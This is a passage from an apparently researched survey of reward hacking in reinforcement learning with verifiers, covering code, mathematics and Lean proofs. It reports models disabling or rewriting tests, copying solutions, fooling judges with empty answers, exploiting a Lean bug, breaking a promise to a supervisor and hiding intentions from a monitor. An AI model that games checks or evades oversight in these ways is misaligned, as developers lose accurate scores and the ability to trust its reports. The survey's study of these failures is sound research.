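q = 0.1: −1 + 0.1 × 4 = −0.6, so the share of errors shrinks.
q = 0.5: −1 + 0.5 × 4 = +1.0, so the share of errors grows.

In this example, the tipping point is a share of one quarter. Above it, growth in the share leads to further growth, because a larger share increases the second term. But the directions change as the model changes, so the condition applies only to the current moment, and the growth may not continue.

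The two terms roughly correspond to the two predictors that Egashira and colleagues found. A trigger's starting frequency affects q, and its conditional advantage indicates whether learning the task tends to spread or suppress the trigger. On this reading, "let me verify" started below its tipping point and "reason step by" started above it. The condition also allows a verifier to accept many errors while their share stays constant, which may be what happened when Zhang's small models trained on leaky MBPP tests without exploiting them much further.

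A model can produce more correct responses even as errors make up a growing share of the responses the verifier accepts. Suppose the pass rate rises from 40% to 60% while the share of errors among the passes rises from 10% to 30%. Correct responses then rise from 36% to 42% of all rollouts. If the share of errors rises to 50% instead, correct responses fall to 30%. Moya and colleagues show that reward rises while correctness falls only when the shift toward errors outweighs the gain from passing more often. A developer can't tell which case applies from the scores alone, because that requires knowing which accepted responses are correct.

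### Seven flawed verifiers with a known true reward

Arunkumar and colleagues compared seven kinds of flawed verifier in experiments on explaining access decisions, where the true reward is known. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. This required only a set of explanations of known quality.

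The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on held-out rules, and each run lasted 150 steps. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a language model to identify cited features | 0.09 | 0.865 |
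| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Rewards relevant features, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Rewards any set of features that settles the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.714 |

Three of the flawed verifiers did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations in the right order, and GRPO learns mainly from the ranking within a group.

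Two verifiers ignored irrelevant features, and the model exploited both by citing too many features. Verifier reward ended at 0.940 in the first run with the verifier that rewards any sufficient set, and at 0.974 with the other verifier. True reward ended below its starting level in both runs.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. Almost every rollout already had the right decision, so every rollout in a group usually received the same reward. This left 137 of the 150 steps with no learning signal. Verifier reward was a perfect 1.000, but the explanations had not improved.

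Randomly misreading features 15% of the time lowered the true reward about as much as the exploited verifiers did. This seems to conflict with Plesner and colleagues' results, but the percentages measure different things. Each explanation involves ten features, so a 15% error rate per feature corrupts about 80% of rollouts. The noisy verifier also gave the model lower scores than it deserved, so a developer would have seen a disappointing reward curve and not mistaken it for mastery.

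Arunkumar and colleagues found that they could approximate the loss of true reward, compared with exact training, by multiplying the selection error, the share of steps with a learning signal, and a constant. The constant was 1.81 for verifiers that score too generously and 0.77 for those that score too harshly. If a verifier picks the worse explanation 20% of the time and half the steps have a signal, the predicted loss is 0.18 for a generous verifier and 0.08 for a harsh one. A model can gain reward by exploiting a generous verifier's errors, whereas a harsh verifier's errors mostly leave good responses unrewarded.

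### What failed to replicate

The constants did not replicate when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software and hardware. They got 0.565 and 0.175. Generous verifiers were still more harmful, but the ratio between the two constants could have been anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5. The original formula was fitted after the first set of runs finished, so its close fit to those runs is weak evidence.

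The size of the drop did not replicate either. The verifier that rewards any sufficient set caused a drop of 0.218 in the original experiments. In ten new runs the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096, and in three of them it was within two standard errors of zero. The team tested the size of the trained component, the numerical precision and the amount of training as possible explanations, but none of them explained the difference.

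As predicted, Phi-3.5-mini lost more true reward when it started from a higher score. It lost 0.017 from a starting score of 0.672, and 0.087 after more preliminary training had raised that score to 0.764. A model may need some competence before it can exploit a verifier, so if a weak model doesn't find an exploit, that is not good evidence that a stronger one won't.

The exploiting model still cited nearly every feature on real access policies it had not seen. It had the highest overall score of the models tested, 0.779, because the score combined finding relevant features with avoiding irrelevant ones, and citing everything raised that combined score on these policies. Only the separate figure for irrelevant features showed the problem.

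### Pleasing the grader in general

Writing "python" earns reward only from a verifier with that flaw. A model could instead learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can hack rewards by learning to skip difficult tests without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good work.

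Ordinary scores can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python loop and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, the gap in the grader's favor is 50 percentage points. Contrasting the grader's preference with users' preference helps to rule out the possibility that the documents only made one style more familiar.

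They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. On average, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Preferences between other parties, such as users and the law, changed much less.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when documents it had seen said that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the main effect was that the model became honest when it believed that honesty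 was rewarded.

Training a model to exploit verifiers also seemed to make it more reward-seeking. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points in the grader's favor, while a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not replicate the increase in reward-seeking during training. This is evidence against the idea that RLVR always makes a model reward-seeking. It doesn't show that the o3 finding was wrong, because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, including their training problems and probably the amount of reinforcement learning.

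Theoretical work suggests that varied training problems can favor reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about reward. *Physics of RL* compares reward-seeking with behaviors that earn reward without such reasoning. In its simplified mathematical model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

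If this is right, varied training has a drawback as well as a benefit. An exploit that works on only one verifier earns little reward when a model trains against hundreds of different ones, so variety should make individual exploits less likely to spread. But working out what a grader rewards can earn reward from all of them, and a model that has learned to do this may find exploits in verifiers it never trained against.

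## Exploited tests in code training

Training can reward a bad program in two ways. The program may be a genuine attempt with a bug that the tests miss, like the function that returns the middle element, or the response may tamper with the grading, for instance by replacing the tests with ones that cannot fail. The reward record looks the same in both cases, but training seems to affect them differently. In experiments so far, the rate of rewarded ordinary bugs stayed fairly steady, while tampering sometimes spread to almost every response.

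### Training on weak tests

Zhang's MBPP experiment compared training against the original weak tests with training against the extra tests from MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. Both sets of runs used the same 250 tasks and five random seeds, with 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang then scored all the models on 292 other tasks, using the extra tests.

Zhang preregistered the comparison by writing down the design and criteria before collecting the data. The weak tests would count as benign if, with 95% confidence, they lowered the model's performance on the new tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points, and if accepted errors did not become more common during training.

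Both conditions held. The gap on the new tasks was 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points, and both sets of models had improved on the starting model, so they had not both failed. The extra 8.37 points of training reward came almost entirely from the 8.82% of rollouts that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

Zhang estimates that about half of the accepted errors were actually wrong programs. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. Its 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster on particular tasks. The estimates for two other model families were 45% and 63%.

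Accepted errors made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. In the other two families, the share stayed flat in one and fell slightly in the other. Zhang later trained those two families for 800 steps and again found no growth. This is weak evidence for one of them, because the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

A small average effect could hide damage on the tasks with the worst tests. Zhang checked for this on 47 held-out tasks with known leaks and found that the models trained on weak tests did 1.60 points worse on them. But in a second family they did 1.39 points better, so there is no consistent sign of damage on these tasks.

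### Finding the leaks before training

Zhang could predict, without training anything, which tasks would produce accepted errors. For each task, the audit sampled 16 programs from the starting model and ran the original and extra tests on them. A task's leakiness was the share of programs that failed the extra tests among those that passed the original ones. If ten programs passed the original tests and four of those failed the extra ones, the leakiness would be 0.4.

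The rank correlation between leakiness and the share of accepted errors during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the tasks had the same order on both measures. Adjusting for task difficulty lowered it only to 0.79. In the other two families, the correlation was 0.81 and 0.70. On tasks the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts were accepted errors, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

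The audit works because the starting models already made most of the same mistakes. Different model families also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, so one audit can be useful for several models.

Sixteen samples can miss leaks, since programs written during training revealed them in 74 tasks where the audit had found none. Still, the errors were concentrated, and repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of them, although some of those repairs would have been to the extra tests. The audit also depends on having better tests for comparison and on the starting model already making the mistake, so it would probably miss an exploit that the model discovers only during training.

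### Weak tests in real repositories

MBPP programs are a few lines long. In more realistic training tasks, a model receives a software project and a problem report, called an issue, and writes a patch. Hidden tests, usually taken from the developers' own fix, decide the reward. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks, and used it to train a 9-billion-parameter model.

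A passing patch counted as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke behavior that worked in both the original code and the reference fix. By this rule, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong. The status of another 37.3% was unclear.

In SWE-Gym, wrong patches made up 19% to 36% of passing patches, however many of the eight patches passed. Rao and colleagues in mathematics, and Li, Wang and colleagues on LeetCode, had found that errors were rarer when more of the group passed. A high pass rate was much weaker evidence of correctness in SWE-Gym, perhaps because the patches can all fix the reported problem but break the same neighboring feature.

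The team then turned their scripts into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 training tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, and training reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points. Reward fell by about as much when the team used the new tests to re-grade patches from models that had never trained on them, so the drop came from more accurate grading. Training on the new tests did little to change the models, which became only 0.4 and 1.8 points more likely to pass them in two comparisons.

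Accuracy on two held-out benchmarks also did not change detectably, which agrees with the MBPP result. This is weaker support than it seems, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches and so could not show whether the model was writing fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues also point to the Arctic-SWE study, which reported a gain from strengthening the tests on 4,889 tasks but relied on single training runs.

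Tests that reject correct patches mattered more in this study. More than half of the tasks had at least one. Models trained on audited tasks, mostly chosen to exclude such tests, scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks. One issue asked for a deprecation warning without specifying its text. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning, but the two that passed matched the original project's wording exactly, and four others failed only because their wording differed. The difference in reward within that group reflected the warning's wording rather than the ability to fix the problem.

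### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue, for 49 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Rajan then compared the behavior of each passing patch with that of the reference fix. On 11 tasks, or 22.4%, a patch passed but behaved differently from the reference.

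The first version of the audit reported a rate of 28.6%, and other papers still cite a figure close to that. Rajan lowered the audit's rate after finding that three of the 14 flagged tasks had passed only because the attacker had written the correct fix. The rate was 57.8% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, so it depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct. Counting only patches that differ on an input the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The attackers had also seen part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not have seen. Without seeing it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks by the looser standard.

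Rates are lower for models that were not asked to cheat. Rajan examined 873 successful attempts from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. A language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, compared with 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. On the leaderboard of a coding benchmark called DeepSWE, only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) met Rajan's standard for a wrong fix. Another audit, TestJack, used different models and rules and rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The difference between these estimates is due more to the standard of proof than to the models.

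Some of the wrong fixes in the training data were hard to classify as honest mistakes. One patch added special handling for the exact case that the test checked. Another detected the tests' random inputs and looked up stored answers. Both patches left the tests unchanged but failed to solve the problem.

### Tampering with the tests

Researchers studying tampering need a task where the model can change the grading but they can still measure the true reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task from a number game. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The model can edit two files, one containing the problem and the other the test. The verifier reward is 1 if the test reports success. A separate check against the original problem gives the true reward, which training never uses.

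Of eight models trained directly with RLVR, two learned to tamper by themselves, and the other six got better at the game.

The results changed when training began by imitating a stronger model, a common preliminary step. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those had passed by tampering, and the filter kept them because it relied on the same test.

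After this step, two models that had previously resisted, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began to tamper during RLVR. Their exploit rates peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts, and verifier reward kept rising while true reward collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hardly tampered after the same preparation, so the contaminated examples were not enough to cause tampering in every model.

The exploit was also very consistent. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered in 96.3% of responses when it always chose its most likely next word, and in 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. It almost always tampered by disabling the check. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to tamper without the imitation step, tampered in about 60% of responses, always by changing the problem's target.

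Removing the tampered examples before the imitation step mostly solved the problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hardly tampered during RLVR, and its true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Penalizing detected tampering during RLVR also worked fairly well. Instructions not to modify the tests made tampering less common, but the stricter version reduced the true reward to zero.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game and also found that training on the test result alone quickly taught the exploit. To counter this, it added a learned reward for resembling a set of demonstrations. The resulting model came close to one trained on the true reward and rarely tampered, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained tampering.

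The habit partly carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few of the tests and used another language model to look for cheating in the solutions that passed them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share judged to be cheating rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. The models now wrote answers to the visible tests into their programs instead of disabling the tests, so they had learned more than one edit.

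### A failed exploit that returned

A drop in tampering during training may be temporary. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all its tests. The models could replace the test function, although they were not prompted to.

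During about the first ten steps, many rollouts replaced the tests, but the reward stayed low because the new tests still contained real checks, which the models' programs failed. Between roughly steps 10 and 25, the models mostly stopped tampering and tried to solve the problems, but they rarely earned reward because the problems were too hard for them. After about step 25, they went back to replacing the tests, this time with ones that could not fail, and successful tampering became the main source of reward. The pattern appeared in all five random seeds for both models.

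At the end of training, Phi-4-mini tampered with the tests in 99.9% of responses when it had access to them. Without access, it solved only 1.2% of problems, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without access. A reward curve rising after step 25 would have looked like the model learning to solve the problems, even though it was losing that ability.

Wu and Tang tested whether a shortage of reward from honest solutions had caused the rebound in tampering. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and did not return to tampering. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to tampering. This is good evidence that an exploit's success depends partly on how else the model can earn reward.

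### Penalizing a shortcut signal

Wu and Tang also tried to stop the tampering by using the model's internal activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, in which one sentence described taking a shortcut and the other described doing the work properly. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences across 60 of the pairs and used the result as a "shortcut direction". A rollout got a higher shortcut score if its activations pointed further in that direction, and the scores separated tampering from other rollouts very well.

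Their remedy, Advantage Modification, uses this score to change the reward before GRPO compares the group. In the more successful version, a rollout with an above-average score has its reward r changed to

r × (1 − 2σ(z)),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the group's average, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1. If z is 1, a reward of 3.5 becomes about −1.6. Rollouts with below-average scores keep their full reward.

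The table shows the percentage of the time each model tampered when it had access to the tests, and the percentage of LeetCode problems it solved without that access.

| Model | Tampered, no remedy | Solved, no remedy | Tampered, with remedy | Solved, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 | 1.9 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 20.1 |
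| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 24.5 |

The remedy recovered much of the lost ability, but every model still tampered in at least 15% of responses. A simpler penalty based on another language model's judgment came fairly close, at 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Because the shortcut penalty compares rollouts within a group, those with below-average scores keep their full reward if every rollout tampers. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying the model access to the tests is usually simpler.

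### When tampering takes over

How often a model uses an exploit at the start of training does not by itself determine when the exploit spreads. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with known loopholes. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts used an exploit. Some models that exploited the tests more often at the start reached onset later than others. Repeated runs with identical settings also differed.

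Exploitation began earlier with more rollouts per problem, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit. It also began earlier when the easy problems came before the hard ones. The effect of ordering fits Wu and Tang's explanation, since honest reward would become scarcer as the problems got harder, but this experiment did not isolate that cause.

Deng and colleagues used some of the runs to build a simulator of how exploits spread. It predicted the typical onset for new training set-ups with a median error of 11.3%, whereas estimates from five actual runs of the same set-up were off by 23.5%. When they used the simulator to reorder the same problems, training lasted 96.6% longer before hacking took over. The new order only delayed the exploit, and the simulator needs earlier runs in which someone could already recognize the exploit.

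### Copied solutions and frontier models

A model can also earn reward by finding the reference solution. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that recovered fixes from a project's history or from leftover copies of the target code. In one environment during an early training run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. So at most about 29% of attempts earned a reward, and at most about 16% earned one without copying.

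Better tests cannot expose this kind of copying, because the copied program is correct, but removing access to the source can. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The model could apparently do about two-thirds of the tasks without copying, so the copying did not show that it lacked the skill.

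Developers of frontier models have seen tampering in their own training too. Khalifa and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a reasoning model learned to rewrite grading scripts and override checks. Under further training pressure, it began to hide its intentions in its reasoning but still carried out the exploit. Deng and colleagues cite the same study to warn that adding a hacking monitor to the reward can teach a model to evade the monitor. They also cite a 2026 report in which Anthropic said that exploits and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them.

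Tampering can have effects beyond the score. Khalifa and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. Ordinary bugs that earn reward may not all carry the same risk, and Zhang's experiment did not test for wider misbehavior.

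### Why some flaws spread

The most important difference is probably how many tasks a flaw works on. Returning the middle element earns reward on the median task and almost nowhere else, while disabling the tests works on every task where the model can access them. Each time disabling the tests earns reward, the model becomes more likely to do it on the next problem.

Models had many more chances to learn an exploit in some of these experiments than in others. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 rollouts in each 400-step run, or 800 groups spread over 250 tasks, so each task came up only about three times. In the SWE-Gym experiment, each task came up two or three times. An ordinary bug in one task's tests could therefore be exploited in only a few groups. Wu and Tang's models went through 3,200 groups, and the same kind of tampering could earn reward in all of them.

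The effect of a false pass also depends on which other samples earn reward. Tampering that always works earns far more than honest attempts that usually fail, as Phi-4-mini's did on hard problems, whereas an ordinary bug that slips through weak tests earns the same reward as a correct program. On the tasks in Zhang's experiment where every audited pass had been an error, the group often contained no correct programs, so training favored wrong programs that passed the tests over programs that failed them.

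Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from their survey that errors tied to particular inputs have more limited effects than errors a model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues found that starting frequency and conditional advantage still matter for errors a model can learn to trigger.

These results don't show that weak tests are safe in longer training, because no experiment here trained on the same weak tests hundreds of times. A bug that is harmless after three visits to a task might become common after three hundred. Many test suites can also share a flaw, for example if one script generates only odd-length lists for all of them. Training might then amplify the resulting mistake much as it amplified tampering, even though every program would still look like an honest attempt.

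## Exploited checkers and agreement rewards in mathematics training

Developers usually score every problem in a mathematics collection with the same checker, so a model that exploits one flaw in it can earn reward on thousands of problems, much as a model can by disabling the tests in code training. Checkers that follow fixed rules rarely accept wrong answers, while models used as judges accept many more. Some training methods have no answer key and reward a model when its answers to the same problem agree.

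### How an answer checker works

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes it by removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, and compares it with the answer key. A checker that compares answers as text will reject 1/2 when the key is 0.5, but one that converts both to numbers first will accept it. One checker that Xin audited compares the answers as text first, then as numbers within a small tolerance, and then uses an algebra program to test whether the two expressions are equal.

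Checkers can reject a correct answer because of how it is written. Xin rewrote answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a period, so any rejection was a mistake. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of them. Another checker accepted every rewrite it could parse, but returned no verdict on the remaining 12.7%. A model's score in mathematics therefore depends partly on the checker's settings, which papers rarely report.

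*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on real responses from language models. The researchers compared the checkers' verdicts with GPT-4o's, after confirming that GPT-4o agreed closely with human judges. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected up to 22% of correct answers on a harder dataset. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, probably because those models solve problems with more complicated answers.

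### A judge that became less reliable in training

A judging model can match equivalent answers such as "180 minutes" and "3 hours". Huang and colleagues applied rules first and used a judge only for answers the rules had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3, compared with 55.0 with rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

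They then fine-tuned the judge on examples of correct verdicts, which made it more accurate on a fixed test. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But the model trained with the better judge peaked at only 55.6. After about 450 steps, its training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of it did not, and by the end of training that assessment had fallen steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with a long string of gibberish.

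Huang and colleagues also attacked the judges directly with 13 kinds of worthless answer on 471 problems. Single symbols fooled the original judge 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%. Gibberish fooled the original judge more often (20.8% versus 10.6%). One could not have predicted from these rates that the model would exploit only the fine-tuned judge.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the model was too weak to exploit the original judge. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same starting model learned to exploit the other judge with one character. The average rate may also hide the two things that matter most to training: whether a particular string passes almost every time, and whether the model happens to sample it.

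xVerify, an existing 3-billion-parameter judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, was much harder to fool. In the attack results that Huang and colleagues highlight, it accepted worthless answers at most 1.1% of the time. When they trained with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. A judge that reasons in text may be easier to mislead because the response can influence its reasoning before the verdict.

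### One phrase for every question

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a more extreme case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, not all of them mathematical, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge saw the question, the response and the reference answer. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. Its entire response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases, and most of the rest were similar openings, such as a statement that it would solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

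This model would have scored very well on most measures of consistency. It gave nearly the same response every time, and it passed on many different questions as well as on repeated samples of one question. Success across tasks is usually better evidence of skill than success on one task, but here a single flaw in the judge let the model pass about nine questions in ten. Reading a few responses would have exposed the problem.

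To see how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues tested ten near-empty responses on five sets of questions, three of them mathematical. The responses included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The last column of the table contains the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Accepted on average (%) | Highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
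| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

These models are now old, and their rates may not apply to current ones. The rates also depend on how the judge is used. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. They suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves, see that their answer matches the key, and approve the response without properly checking it. This would explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted more empty responses on easy problems than on hard ones, but not why Claude 4 Sonnet accepted an average of 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on the much harder AIME.

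Differences in set-up may also explain why the two teams got such different results for the same judge. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols only 0.4% of the time. Developers therefore have to test a judge with the exact prompt and type of problem they will use in training.

More careful judging does not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason before deciding and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B's average false-positive rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Fine-tuning a judge on 20,000 solutions cut off after their first sentence and labeled wrong was more effective. Its average rate fell to 0.1%, and it still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers.

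Zhao and colleagues did not use this judge in training, where a model could search for new weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe another study that did train against a hardened judge. Before hardening, five of ten runs on one set of mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Hardening prevented the collapses, but a new search still found phrases that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Only half of the original runs collapsed, which also shows that the outcome depends on what a model happens to try, so a run without hacking is weak evidence that the judge is safe.

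### What a proof checker confirms

Checking a formal proof seems to require no judgment. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write theorems and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A model in training receives a formal statement and earns a reward if Lean accepts its proof.

Lean's kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the problem its author intended. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used sets of Lean problems. Some of the mistakes they found came from Lean's conventions. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. It seems obvious that a − b + b always equals a, but this is false for natural numbers in Lean.

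Other formal statements left out a condition or part of the question. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases when equality holds. The formal version required only the inequality, so a correct proof of it solves only half of the original problem.

A third kind of mistake makes a problem trivial. One formal statement assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than a given length, but its definition of a period allowed a trivial one that every sequence has. The assumptions were therefore contradictory. Because a contradiction implies any conclusion, a prover that found it could finish the proof without doing any of the intended mathematics.

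At least one prover seems to have learned to exploit wrongly formalized problems. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute and Zhu (2025) described such a problem from miniF2F, a popular benchmark. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved it by deriving a contradiction from the problem's assumptions, while another leading prover failed. They suggested that the model might have learned to recognize such mistakes during training. One example can't establish that, since looking for a contradiction is also a normal proof technique.

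Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, a computer could confirm the defect, for instance with a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions were contradictory. The rest were possible defects, and some versions shared problems, so neither number gives an error rate. Not all the defects raise scores, because a false statement can't be proved honestly.

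### A prover that exploited a software bug

The best-documented exploit of a Lean bug also involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. The bug concerned `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for useful theorems. A finished proof should not contain `apply?`, because it leaves a gap, as does `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally warns about such gaps, but in versions before 4.20.0, a particular mismatch between levels of Lean's type system could suppress the warning and make an incomplete proof look complete.

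Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three DeepSeek proofs that relied on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The smaller version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, produced the PutnamBench proofs.

DeepSeek had noticed that this smaller version solved some problems that its 671-billion-parameter version could not, and discussed this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller model may have learned to exploit `apply?` while the larger one did not. The evidence is circumstantial, but Rute (2025) noted that the smaller model often used a trick with cardinal numbers that triggers the bug. Rute expected the correction to change the miniF2F score by only one problem, but the exploit could still account for much of what looked like a new skill.

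In another forum post, *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) argued that a model will find any flaw in its proof checker if it explores enough. Ammanamanchi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. This is a sensible assumption when designing a checker but too strong as a prediction, since the larger DeepSeek model apparently did not learn the trick.

Researchers have continued to find gaps in and around Lean. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug found in July with help from an OpenAI model. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use the bug to prove anything. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another bug with a bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked. *NanoProof* (2026) found that the interface between its training system and Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs, so it rechecked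 all its final proofs as standalone files.

Most of these loopholes are fairly easy to close. The Lean community has released a separate program, comparator, that re-checks proofs and allows only a conservative set of axioms. The July kernel bug did not affect it. The Chinese company Meituan trained its prover, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), with a further check that compares the theorem in the finished proof with the original, to catch proofs that change the statement or add a convenient axiom.

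None of these checks can establish whether the original statement was right. *ProofGate*, an audit tool for provers, therefore combines checks of the proof with an attempt to disprove the statement and a score for how closely the statement matches the original problem in ordinary language. If a prover passes consistently and its proofs also pass an independent check, the main remaining doubt is whether it proved the right statement.

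### Rewarding agreement

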